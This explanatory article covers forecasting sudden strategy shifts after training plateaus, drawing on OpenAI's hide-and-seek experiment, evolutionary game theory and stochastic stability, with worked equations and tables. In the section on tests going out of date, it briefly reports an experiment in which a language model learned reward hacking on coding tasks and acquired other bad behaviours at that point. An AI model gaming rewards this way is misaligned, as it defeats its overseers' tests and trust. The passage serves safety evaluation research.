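# Predicting abrupt strategy shifts in trained agents from long training plateaus

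## What counts as a plateau and an abrupt shift?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to earn more of it. Progress is often uneven. An agent may behave in much the same way for a long stretch of training, called a plateau, and then switch to a new strategy within a small part of the run. Researchers want to predict these shifts from measurements taken during the plateau. Their attempts draw on evolutionary game theory, neural network theory and a fairly small body of experiments.

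The best-known example is a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI set two teams of simulated agents against each other. The experiment is now dated, and its default network of 1.6 million parameters is tiny by present standards, but the strategies are easy to follow and they recorded roughly when each one appeared.

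One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a space with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab an object or lock an object in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders score +1 while all are out of sight and −1 while a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers score the opposite. An agent loses 10 points for straying too far outside the play area and gets no points for touching a box or a ramp.

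| Strategy | Team | Games played when it appeared | Games since the previous strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | both | early | – |
| Building a fort from boxes and locking it | hiders | about 25 million | – |
| Climbing into the fort by a ramp | seekers | about 100 million | 75 million |
| Dragging the ramps to the edge and locking them | hiders | about 110 million | 10 million |
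| "Surfing" on a box to the fort | seekers | about 380 million | 270 million |
| Locking every box before building | hiders | later, no count given | – |

In box surfing, a seeker drags a box to one of the locked ramps, walks up the ramp onto the box, and rides it to the fort. This works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it is off the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage and "were surprised" by the two that followed. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's own account of the project, adds that the team had not known the environment allowed some of these strategies.

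### The vocabulary of learning agents

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. In hide-and-seek, the policy is a neural network that takes positions and velocities as input and outputs probabilities of moving, grabbing and locking. One complete game is an episode, and the reward an agent collects over an episode is its return. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the agent's goal as maximizing the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

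Regret is how far the average return falls short of the best possible. Suppose a team of hiders stays out of sight for 100 of the 144 scoring steps and is in view for the other 44. Its undiscounted return is 100 − 44 = 56. If the team averages 56 and the best policy against the same seekers would average 120, its regret is 64.

Training itself works by lowering a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network is doing at present. A small case shows the mechanics. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind chatbots, to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. At every step the training program draws 256 fresh sequences, computes the network's average error on them, and works out for each weight w which direction of change would reduce that error. Then it moves all the weights a little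 in that direction. In its simplest form this gradient step is

w ← w − η∇L(w),

where L is the loss, ∇L its slope with respect to the weights, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of step, with a loss built so that lowering it makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

In self-play, the agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. The natural resting point for this process is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every player is playing a best response, the strategy that earns them the most against what the others are doing. At that point, nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to pick each option a third of the time.

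Agents in self-play can plateau for a long time without having reached an equilibrium. In hide-and-seek, for about 270 million episodes after the hiders began locking the ramps, the seekers had a better reply available but had not found it.

Chance affects a training run through the random seed, which starts the computer's random-number generator and so fixes the initial weights and the course of every game. Runs with identical settings but different seeds are the closest this field has to a repeated experiment. Baker and colleagues ran three, which is few for estimating how much the timing varies. In a separate test of scale, their default set-up took 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence, compared with about 110 million in the main account. Timing is somewhat steadier in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks,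 reports that abilities generally emerge at similar stages across seeds, though some runs differ substantially.

Settings matter at least as much as random seeds. When Baker and colleagues cut the batch, the amount of experience used for each gradient step, from 64,000 chunks of play to 16,000 or 8,000, the agents did not reach ramp defence in the episodes allowed. Removing the walls reduced the number of stages from six to four, and also fixing the team size reduced it to two. The table above therefore describes one game under one training setup, and a forecaster could not have predicted these stages from the game's rules.

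### Flat by which measure, sudden on which clock

A plateau is a long stretch of training in which measured performance or behaviour hardly changes. An abrupt shift is a change in behaviour that takes a small fraction of the time the preceding plateau took. The cut-off is a matter of convention, but a tenth is reasonable. Both definitions require specifying what is measured and how training time is counted.

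Some researchers define plateaus with numerical thresholds. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026), a study of an alternative to ordinary gradient training, counts a plateau when the loss stays within 3% of a baseline for at least 50 steps and accuracy stays near the level of guessing. The baseline is the loss of a predictor that gives the same answer to every input. The plateau ends at the first later reading where the loss is below 90% of that baseline. Other thresholds would change where a plateau starts and ends, but two people applying this rule to the same curve will agree.

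Choosing a measure is harder in self-play because reward is a poor guide to changes in strategy. If hiders and seekers improve at the same pace, the score between them stays the same even as both change a great deal. The score can also change without any new strategy, and may not move in the expected direction when one appears. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many ended up locked. These measures are also limited, since distance moved doesn't show direction.

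The same gap between measures appears in training without an opponent. Between steps 50 and 150 of Gopalani and Hu's run, the loss barely fell, but the network's attention, the part that selects which inputs to combine, was already shifting towards the right numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes more generally that most transitions are too small to show up in the overall loss, so a flat curve is not evidence that nothing is changing. The choice of measure can also make a change look more sudden. In grokking, a network succeeds on unseen data long after it has memorised its training data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that this often looks striking largely because researchers plot accuracy, and that it looks less abrupt in plots of the loss.

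Then there is the clock. Consider an invented run of a million steps in which an agent's success rate goes as follows.

| Step | Success rate | Position on a linear axis | Position on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.001% of the width | 17% of the width |
| 100 | 25% | 0.01% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 1% | 67% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 10% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

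The success rate rises from 5% to 75% in the first hundredth of a plot with a linear axis, so the change looks abrupt. The same numbers form a steady slope on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width. But a logarithmic axis makes late changes look more abrupt. If an agent stays flat for 500,000 steps and then improves steadily over the next 500,000, the improvement takes up half of a linear plot but only 5% of a logarithmic one. Published plots of grokking often use logarithmic axes, so the axis is worth checking before calling a change sudden.

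Comparing durations in raw training steps removes the illusion. The table shows no plateau before the rise, and the late-improving run takes as long to change as it spent on its plateau, so neither counts as an abrupt shift. A run that stays flat for 500,000 steps and changes over the next 5,000 does count, however it is plotted.

Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, worked out a more careful version of this comparison. They fit an S-shaped curve to accuracy over time,

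A(t) = a·Erf(s(t − t\*)) + b,

where Erf is a standard S-shaped function, t\* is the moment of the jump, s is its sharpness, and a and b only set the height. They fit one such curve to accuracy on the training data and another to accuracy on unseen data, then compare the two, which cancels out how slow the task is overall. In both of their settings the jump became less sharp as the delay before it grew. A long wait, then, is no sign that the change will be especially sudden.

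A change can look abrupt when plotted against training steps if each step starts to move the weights further. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), which studies how language models learn grammar, tested for this by plotting the learning curve against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the length of the path they had travelled. The jump stayed abrupt on all three scales.

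For hide-and-seek, the published episode counts show when each strategy appeared, but not how long it took to spread. A long plateau clearly preceded box surfing, but readers have to judge from the curves of box and ramp movement how abrupt the change was.

### Three separate forecasts

Predicting a shift can mean predicting whether it will happen, when it will happen, or what the agent will do afterwards. A method can succeed at one of these and fail completely at the others.

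Not every plateau leads to a shift, so we can't assume that one is coming. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a search agent that was rewarded only for correct final answers. Its performance improved, levelled off around step 2,000, and stayed below that of a smaller published system. The guide attributes this to the reward, which carries no information about how to search.

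Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the key never works, so the agent should switch to a hammer after a few failures. When the starting model rarely tried the hammer, a run nearly always learned to switch tools everywhere or not at all. Training uses groups of attempts at the same puzzle, and one can compute beforehand how many groups should contain at least one successful switch. One in ten runs learned to switch when the expected number over a run was about 10, half did at about 35, and nine in ten did at about 80. This number predicts how likely a run is to learn the switch, but not when, and two runs with the same settings could still end with opposite results.

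Even when a shift is certain to happen, its timing can be hard to predict. Suppose that, until a shift happens, each episode has a one in 100 million chance of producing one (this chance is called the hazard rate). A shift will almost surely happen eventually, after 100 million episodes on average. But one run in ten will shift within the first 11 million episodes, and one in ten will still not have shifted after 230 million. To predict the timing more precisely, a forecaster needs something that changes as the shift approaches.

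Such a quantity is a warning signal, and its lead time is the number of training steps between the signal and the shift. In experiments on grokking in modular addition, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports a signal from the curvature of the loss that came about 30,000 steps before the jump at a low learning rate, or 92% of the training up to the jump. At high learning rates, the signal and the jump came at the same time, so there was no warning. Lead time can be computed only after the shift. Someone who sees the signal during a live run does not yet know whether the shift is 300 steps away or 30,000, or whether the signal is a false alarm.

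Predicting what the new behaviour will be is harder still, because someone must first have thought of it. The designers of hide-and-seek knew the rules, the physics and every earlier strategy, but they did not anticipate box surfing. A perfect alarm at 379 million episodes would have alerted them to watch closely, without identifying the boxes as the thing to watch.

### Why a passed test can go out of date

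Developers test their systems at particular moments, and a test run during a plateau measures the agent's policy on that plateau. Baker and colleagues tested agents from each of their six stages on other tasks. In a memory test, which required returning to a starting point after locking a box, scores rose from stage to stage, and the final agents did 20% better than the earliest. In a test of keeping track of boxes that had moved out of sight, agents from the running-and-chasing stage did extremely well, but later ones lost the ability. Skill at building things had little relation to the stage. An examiner who judged the later agents by tests of the early ones would have underestimated their memory and overestimated their ability to keep track of hidden boxes.

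The stakes are higher with language models. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about reward hacking (collecting reward through a loophole instead of doing the task) and then trained it on real coding environments. The model picked up a range of other bad behaviours at the exact point where it learned to hack. A test shortly before that point would have correctly found no problems, but it would have been little help in predicting the change.

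One response is to test frequently and at a steady pace, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, recommends. The review faults one company for tying new evaluations partly to "meaningful new capabilities", arguing that by the time anyone notices a jump, it may already be larger than the company's safeguards can handle.

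## How does evolutionary game theory describe agents that learn?

Evolutionary game theory began in biology. It studies large populations in which each animal plays a fixed strategy, such as fighting or yielding over food. Strategies that earn more become more common, without any animal having to reason about the game. The equations that describe this change also describe simple learning agents if we replace the share of animals playing a strategy with the probability that an agent picks an action. They are simple enough to show how long a plateau lasts and what ends it.

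The stag hunt illustrates most of the theory. Two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets a payoff of 4. A hunter who goes for hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes for stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria.

Now take a large population that meets in random pairs, and let x be the share that hunts stag. A stag hunter earns 4x on average, a hare hunter earns 3, and the population as a whole averages ū = 4x² + 3(1 − x). The replicator equation gives the rate at which the share xᵢ of any strategy i changes:

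dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū),

where uᵢ is that strategy's average payoff against the current population. Strategies that beat the average grow, and the rest shrink. For stag hunting, uᵢ − ū works out as (1 − x)(4x − 3), so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3).

The last factor changes sign at the tipping point x = 0.75. Stag hunting spreads to everyone if x starts above this value and dies out if x starts below it. The hare equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it, therefore covers three quarters of the range.

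### Why trial and error follows the same equation

Cross's rule is one of the simplest models of reinforcement. It requires payoffs between 0 and 1, so we divide those of the stag hunt by 4. After each game, the agent moves the probability of the action it just played towards 1 by a fraction αu of the remaining distance, where u is the payoff it received and α is a small step size, such as 0.01. The probabilities of all other actions shrink by the same fraction.

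The average effect on the probability x of hunting stag takes three steps to find:

1. With probability x the agent hunts stag, and x rises on average by αu_S(1 − x), where u_S is the average payoff of stag.
2. With probability 1 − x it hunts hare, and x falls by αu_Hx, where u_H is the payoff of hare.
3. Weighting the two changes by their probabilities gives an average change of αx(1 − x)(u_S − u_H), which equals αx(u_S − ū).

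That is the replicator equation, with α setting the speed. The factor x appears because the agent learns about an action only by trying it.

The change in x from a single game is very different from the average change. Suppose two such agents both hunt stag with probability 0.8, and α is 0.01. A successful hunt raises an agent's x by 0.002, a failed one leaves it unchanged, and a hare lowers it by 0.006. On average, x rises by only 0.00008 per game, and it takes about 1,500 games for that drift to match the random scatter. Smaller steps help because the agent then averages over more games before x has moved far. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that as α shrinks to zero, the learning process converges to the replicator equation. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, adds the condition that matters for plateaus, which is that the match holds over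 any fixed, finite stretch of time but is not guaranteed to last indefinitely.

Neural networks usually learn by policy gradient, taking gradient steps that raise expected return. The network gives each action a score, and the softmax function makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares this with the replicator equation. The score of action a rises at the rate u(a) − ū under the replicator equation, but at π(a)[u(a) − ū] under policy gradient, where π(a) is the action's current probability. The score of an action the agent rarely takes therefore rises very slowly under policy gradient, even if that action has become the best one available.

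In the stag hunt, the extra factor turns the equation into dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²(4x − 3). The tipping point is still 0.75, but x changes more slowly near 0 and 1. One way to measure the slowdown is to calculate how long a rare action takes to catch on once it starts to earn 1 more than the only alternative.

| Starting probability | Learner | Time to reach 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
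| 1 in 1,000 | replicator | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | policy gradient | 500 | 13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | replicator | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | policy gradient | 5,000 | 13 |

Making the action ten times rarer adds about 2 time units to the wait under the replicator equation but multiplies it by ten under policy gradient. Only the policy-gradient learner's shift meets the one-tenth cut-off for abruptness. Practical training programs rescale their gradients, so these times aren't forecasts for a real run, but they do show that two learners with the same payoffs and end state can have plateaus of very different lengths.

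Hennes and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments. In one, a player of matching pennies faced an opponent who showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The player also had a third option that always lost. The total shortfall against the best single action grew in proportion to the number of rounds for the policy-gradient learner, but stayed constant for Hedge, a step-by-step version of the replicator equation. Their remedy, called NeuRD, drops the factor π(a) from the update. They also tested it with neural networks on three small card games, with 40 random starts for each, including runs in which the rewards changed sign every 330,000 learning steps. In all three games, NeuRD approached equilibrium faster than policy gradient and got closer to it.

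*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes the same mismatch and that natural gradient ascent also removes it. This method measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the scores.

Exploration changes the picture again. Q-learning agents estimate the value of each action and usually pick the best one, but a setting called the temperature, τ, makes them try the others too. As Garrido-Merchán sets out, one version of Q-learning follows the replicator equation plus a term that pushes all actions towards equal probability. For the stag hunt this gives

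dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(4x − 3)/τ − ln(x/(1 − x))].

At low temperatures there are still two stable states, one where nearly everyone hunts stag and one where nearly everyone hunts hare. Above a temperature of about 0.28, the stag state disappears, and even a population that starts out hunting only stag shifts to hare. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) attributes to Stefanos Leonardos and Georgios Piliouras the general result that exploration can change which equilibria are stable.

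### Waiting beside a tipping point

At exactly x = 0.75, stag and hare earn the same and nothing changes. Slightly above it, stag earns slightly more, so x creeps upwards. Write y for the distance from the tipping point. When y is small, the replicator equation simplifies to dy/dt = 0.75y, because x(1 − x) is close to 0.1875 and 4x − 3 equals 4y. The distance grows exponentially, and the time it takes to grow from y₀ to some larger y₁ is

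t = ln(y₁/y₀)/0.75.

Starting 0.0001 above the tipping point instead of 0.01 is a hundred times closer, which lengthens the wait by ln(100)/0.75, or about 6 time units. The exact solution of the full equation gives nearly the same extra wait.

| Starting share of stag hunters | Time to reach 80% | Time from 80% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.751 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.7501 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
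| 0.750001 | 14.6 | 3.2 |

Predicting when the population will move is much easier here than predicting where it will go. A rough estimate of its distance from 0.75 gives a decent estimate of the timing, since an error by a factor of 100 shifts the predicted time by only 6 units. But a population at 0.7499 ends up hunting hare, while one at 0.7501 ends up hunting stag, and the two look the same for most of the wait.

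The logarithm also makes it hard to get a very long plateau this way. For the wait to last ten times as long as the climb from 80% to 95%, the population would have to start less than three trillionths above the tipping point. No learner that takes random steps can stay that close. With a step size of 0.01, a single successful hunt moves x by 0.0025, which is 25 times the distance in the third row. So a plateau of hundreds of millions of episodes, like the one before box surfing in hide-and-seek, probably has some other cause than a lucky start near an unstable equilibrium.

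With two separate learners instead of a population, the tipping point becomes a saddle point, an equilibrium that learners approach from some directions and move away from in others. If one agent hunts stag with probability 0.80 and the other with 0.70, each reacts to the other's probability, so both at first move towards 0.75. Their average hardly changes during this approach, and a small imbalance between them determines which way they finally leave.

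Hunting stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because everyone gets 4 there and only 3 at the other. Hunting hare is risk dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for someone who has no idea what the partner will do. Against a partner equally likely to do either, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3. In a symmetric game with two strategies, like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium also has the larger basin of attraction. A group that starts from random behaviour will therefore usually settle on hunting hare, even though everyone would prefer the stag equilibrium. Without random mistakes, the group would then stay there forever.

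### Where the match breaks down

Large learning steps are the most obvious problem for the replicator equation. If an agent that hunts stag with probability 0.8 happens to catch one hare, a step size of 0.5 lowers that probability to 0.5, far below the tipping point, whereas the replicator equation predicts that it will keep rising.

Smaller steps can also change the long-run outcome. Garrido-Merchán analyzes a version of matching pennies where each player adjusts a single number. In continuous time, the players circle the equilibrium forever. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from equilibrium grows by half a percent with each step, so after 200 steps they are 2.7 times as far away as when they started. Reducing the step size slows this drift but doesn't stop it.

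Neural networks also break an assumption in the derivation from Cross's rule, which treats each probability as a separate number that only its own payoffs can change. In a network, the probabilities in all situations depend on the same weights, so learning to lock a ramp can change how an agent handles a box. The exact match between NeuRD and Hedge applies to a table of separate scores for a single situation, but for networks Hennes and colleagues relied mostly on experiments. Sharing weights can also create saddle points unrelated to opponents.

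The replicator equation describes how the shares of different strategies in a population change, but a single agent in self-play trains against a copy of itself and has only one policy at a time. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disc Game Dynamics* that this is a form of adaptive dynamics, a model from biology in which every member of the population has the same traits and a slightly different mutant occasionally takes over. The traits change in the direction of whichever small mutation would do best against the current population.

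In the stag hunt, a mutant that hunts stag with probability w, in a population that does so with probability x, earns 4wx + 3(1 − w). Raising w by a little changes this at the rate 4x − 3. The equation is therefore

dx/dt = C(x)(4x − 3),

where C(x) is never negative and depends on how the agent or the mutations produce variation. All the learners considered so far, apart from those that explore, fit this form.

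| How x changes | C(x) | Extra wait from starting 100 times closer to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adjusts the probability directly | 1 | 1.2 |
| Replicator equation, Cross's rule | x(1 − x) | 6.1 |
| Policy gradient with softmax | 2x²(1 − x)² | 16.4 |

With only two actions, then, self-play has the same tipping point as a population and differs only in speed. In larger games, the two also differ in which strategies they can reach. The replicator equation only changes the shares of strategies that are already present, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. A self-playing network can reach a policy that nobody listed beforehand, but only through small changes that each improve its results against its current policy.

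Training against past copies of itself also changes how an agent's strategy moves. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues solved the equations for a simple zero-sum game in which strategies are points on a disc and advantage is cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. The agent's strategy circles the centre at a fixed distance when it trains against its current self, but spirals outwards to the edge when it trains against the average of all its past selves.

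Researchers can apply the replicator equation to complicated agents by treating each whole trained agent as one strategy and using measured win rates as payoffs. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) explains that this approach reveals basins of attraction for only three or four agents at a time, so it proposes a coarser method that handles more. Both methods require agents that have already been trained, so neither could have included a win rate for box surfing before a seeker had learned to surf on boxes.

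### Cycles in which each plateau outlasts the one before

Rock-paper-scissors has no tipping point of this kind, because every strategy loses to another. If the payoff for a win equals the penalty for a loss, the population circles the equilibrium in a closed loop under the replicator equation. Average return is zero at every point of the loop, so a plot of return is flat while the mix of strategies keeps changing. Garrido-Merchán warns that a standard training log contains nothing to distinguish this from a run that has settled down.

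If losses outweigh gains, the loop widens until the population is almost all rock, then almost all paper, then almost all scissors. Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −2, and nearly everyone plays rock. The average payoff is then close to 0. Paper scores 1 against rock, so its share grows like eᵗ, where t is time, while scissors scores −2, so its share shrinks like e⁻²ᵗ.

Suppose rock is common and paper starts with a share of e⁻¹⁰, about 5 in 100,000. Paper takes 10 time units to become common, and in that time the share of scissors falls to about e⁻²⁰. Scissors beats paper, but it then needs 20 units to recover from that share, while rock falls to e⁻⁴⁰. Each strategy dominates for twice as long as the one before because a loss lowers a strategy's payoff by twice as much as a win raises it. Every takeover, measured from a 10% share to 90%, takes about 3 units.

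| Most of the population plays | Share of the next strategy at the start | Length of the spell | Takeover as a fraction of the spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 30% |
| Paper | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 20 | 15% |
| Scissors | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 40 | 8% |
| Rock | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 80 | 4% |

From the third row on, these count as abrupt shifts after a plateau. Average return stays near 0 during each spell and falls to about −0.25 during a takeover, when many games end in a win for one side and a larger loss for the other.

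An observer can predict the next plateau from past ones here because the length of one plateau determines how rare the strategy after next becomes, and that rarity determines how long the following plateau lasts. After timing two plateaus, the observer can use the ratio of their lengths to calculate the length of the third. The observer also knows which strategy comes next, and so can predict that a shift will happen, when it will happen, and which strategy will take over.

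The pattern doesn't depend on these particular payoffs. Sorin, Zaks and Nepomnyashchy (2026), in *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics*, derive it for three competing species, one of which grows at a different rate from the others. In that case, a spell can be shorter than the one before it. If the first species grows at half the rate of the others and the strength of competition is 2.5, their formulas give spells in the proportions 100, 25, 100, 150, 37.5, 150. Neighbouring spells show no clear trend, but each spell is 1.5 times as long as the previous one *near the same species*. Postlethwaite and Rucklidge (2019), in *A trio of heteroclinic bifurcations*, also tie the slowdown to the ratio between how fast the losing strategy shrinks and how fast the winning one grows.

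Fictitious play, a quite different learning rule, can behave in the same way. Each player picks the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) ran it on a generalised rock-paper-scissors game that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1964. From Shapley's starting point, the players repeated the same choices in runs that grew exponentially longer.

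Such a forecast can fail in several ways. In a population of a million, a share of 2 × 10⁻⁹ is less than one individual, so scissors would already have died out by the second row of the table. Nothing would then beat paper, and its plateau would never end. Postlethwaite and Rucklidge note that in a finite population with random events, one strategy is certain to take over for good eventually. Exploration, by contrast, keeps strategies from dying out. If every action keeps a probability of at least one in a million, no strategy needs more than about 14 time units to come back, so the spells stop lengthening at around that point.

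In games with more strategies, the order of visits also need not be fixed. *A New Type of Irregular Motion in a Class of Game Dynamics* describes systems in which the stays still lengthen geometrically overall, but their order and individual lengths are irregular. Past plateaus are then evidence that the next shift will probably take longer to arrive than the last one did, but they are very little help in predicting where it will lead.

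To check whether a training run is cycling, Garrido-Merchán suggests saving copies of the agent during self-play and ranking them with α-Rank. In a test on rock-paper-scissors, the method gave all three strategies the same score. When one strategy beat both others, it received nearly all of the total score. Even scores across the saved copies are therefore a sign that the agent may be cycling rather than improving.

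### What populations of learning agents do

Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far these predictions hold when every member of a population learns. They simulated 200,000 agents, each with its own softmax policy. At every step, they paired the agents at random, and each agent updated its policy once. Some populations used ordinary policy gradient, and others used LOLA, a learning rule that takes into account that an agent's opponent is also about to learn from the game.

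The stag hunt gave each agent s if both hunted stag, 1 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone, so the tipping point for policy gradient was 1/s. The agents started around an even mix of the two actions. The policy-gradient population quickly settled on hare, and the LOLA population settled on stag. A LOLA agent takes into account that hunting stag more often will make its partner do so too, which lowers the tipping point. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the formula with a look-ahead step of 1 lowers it from 0.75 to about 0.57.

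They also mixed the two kinds of agent. At s = 1.8, the whole population moved to stag only when more than 86% were LOLA agents. At s = 2, no LOLA agents were needed. This fits the simple theory well, since the policy-gradient tipping point is 0.56 at s = 1.8, just above where the agents started, and exactly 0.5 at s = 2.

The theory did less well on the hawk-dove game, in which two hawks injure each other, a hawk takes everything from a dove, and two doves share. A single policy-gradient agent in self-play learned to mix the two actions. The population behaved the same on average, but its members split into near-pure hawks and near-pure doves. With LOLA, even the averages differed. A single agent in self-play played hawk 70% of the time, which is not an equilibrium, while the population averaged the equilibrium mix. Bouteiller and colleagues attribute the populations' equilibrium averages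 to random pairing, and expect fixed pairs to reach a different outcome.

The rock-paper-scissors runs come closest to a plateau with a sudden end. Wins and losses were equal in size, so the replicator equation predicts steady circling. The policy-gradient agents instead wandered at first, then split into three equal groups, one almost always playing rock, one paper and one scissors. They stayed there because policy gradient barely changes the probability of a rarely used action. After about 4,000 steps, random drift had made the groups slightly unequal. A few agents at a time began switching to the strategy that beat the largest group, which created a new largest group, and the population started to cycle. The payoffs had not changed and the average policy had been close to equilibrium, so the measurement to watch in this case was the balance between the groups. LOLA populations skipped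 this phase and went straight to the equilibrium mix, even when 70% of the agents were ordinary policy-gradient learners.

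## How long do learners stay at one equilibrium before moving to another?

In the stag hunt, a group that has settled on hare stays there forever if nobody makes a mistake. But learning agents do make mistakes, either by exploring or by drawing the wrong lesson from an unlucky batch of games. Usually the group returns to hare at once, but occasionally enough mistakes coincide to push it past the tipping point, and it settles on stag. The expected time before a switch depends mainly on how many mistakes must coincide to cause it.

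### Counting mistakes

Biologists traditionally call a strategy stable if a population playing it can repel one small group of mutants. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990), Foster and Young considered continual disturbances instead. A population may recover from each small disturbance alone but eventually abandon its strategy after an unlucky series of them. They showed that the states that are stable under continual disturbances can differ from those that pass the traditional test.

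Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob built this idea into a model of equilibrium selection in 1993. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) also uses it, in a model where players see a sample of what others did in the past, choose the best reply to it, and occasionally choose something else by mistake. When the chance of a mistake, ε, is very small, the population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium. An equilibrium that keeps a positive long-run probability as ε goes to zero is called stochastically stable.

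To find it, one counts mistakes:

1. List the equilibria in which the group could settle if nobody made mistakes.
2. For each pair, find the path from one to the other that needs the fewest mistakes. Best replies are free and each mistake costs 1. A path with k mistakes has a probability of order εᵏ, so for small ε the cheapest path matters far more than the rest.
3. For each equilibrium, draw one arrow out of every other equilibrium so that all the arrows eventually lead to it. This is a tree. Add up the costs of its arrows and keep the cheapest tree.
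4. The equilibrium with the cheapest tree of all is stochastically stable.

With two equilibria, each tree is a single arrow, so learners spend more time in the long run at the equilibrium that is harder to leave. This is not guaranteed with three or more equilibria.

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 5 |
| B | 7 | – | 1 |
| C | 7 | 2 | – |

The minimum number of mistakes in a tree leading to C is 5 + 1 = 6. The minimum is 5 + 2 = 7 for B and 7 + 1 = 8 for A, where B reaches A by way of C. So C is stochastically stable, even though leaving it takes only two mistakes and leaving A takes five. If ε is 0.01, a single stay lasts on the order of 10,000 steps at C and 10 billion at A. In the long run, the process still spends most of its time at C because it keeps returning there from B and hardly ever gets back to A.

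The length of a plateau depends on the easiest way out of it, so we can't forecast it just by knowing which equilibrium is stochastically stable.

### Ten stag hunters

Suppose ten players have the payoffs used so far: 4 each for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare, and 0 for hunting stag alone. In every period, each player chooses the best reply to the share of all ten who hunted stag in the previous period, but with probability ε does the opposite. The tipping point of 0.75 is 7.5 players, so if everyone starts by hunting hare, eight must hunt stag by mistake in the same period before stag becomes the best reply. If everyone starts by hunting stag, only three must hunt hare by mistake before hare becomes the best reply. As ε shrinks, the wait to leave all hare therefore grows like ε⁻⁸, and the wait to leave all stag grows like ε⁻³.

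In this version of the model, the chance of leaving an equilibrium in any one period is the chance that enough players make mistakes at once, so we can calculate the average waits directly.

| Players | ε | Mistakes to leave hare | Periods before leaving hare | Mistakes to leave stag | Periods before leaving stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 8 | 2.7 million | 3 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 8 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 3 | 8,800 |
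| 30 | 0.1 | 23 | 10¹⁷ | 8 | 130 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 23 | 5 × 10³⁹ | 8 | 2 billion |

If mistakes become ten times rarer, learners stay at the stag equilibrium about 600 times as long and at the hare equilibrium 84 million times as long. (The powers of ε alone would give 1,000 and 100 million, but they are accurate only when ε is very small, and here it starts at 0.1.) Tripling the number of players has a similar effect, because the number of mistakes needed to leave an equilibrium grows in proportion to the population.

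The shift itself takes a period or two. By the definition used here, nearly all of these are abrupt shifts after a plateau.

If one randomly chosen player revises at a time, mistakes can build up over several steps, as long as they come faster than the other players' corrections. Revising one at a time changes the constants but not the powers of ε.

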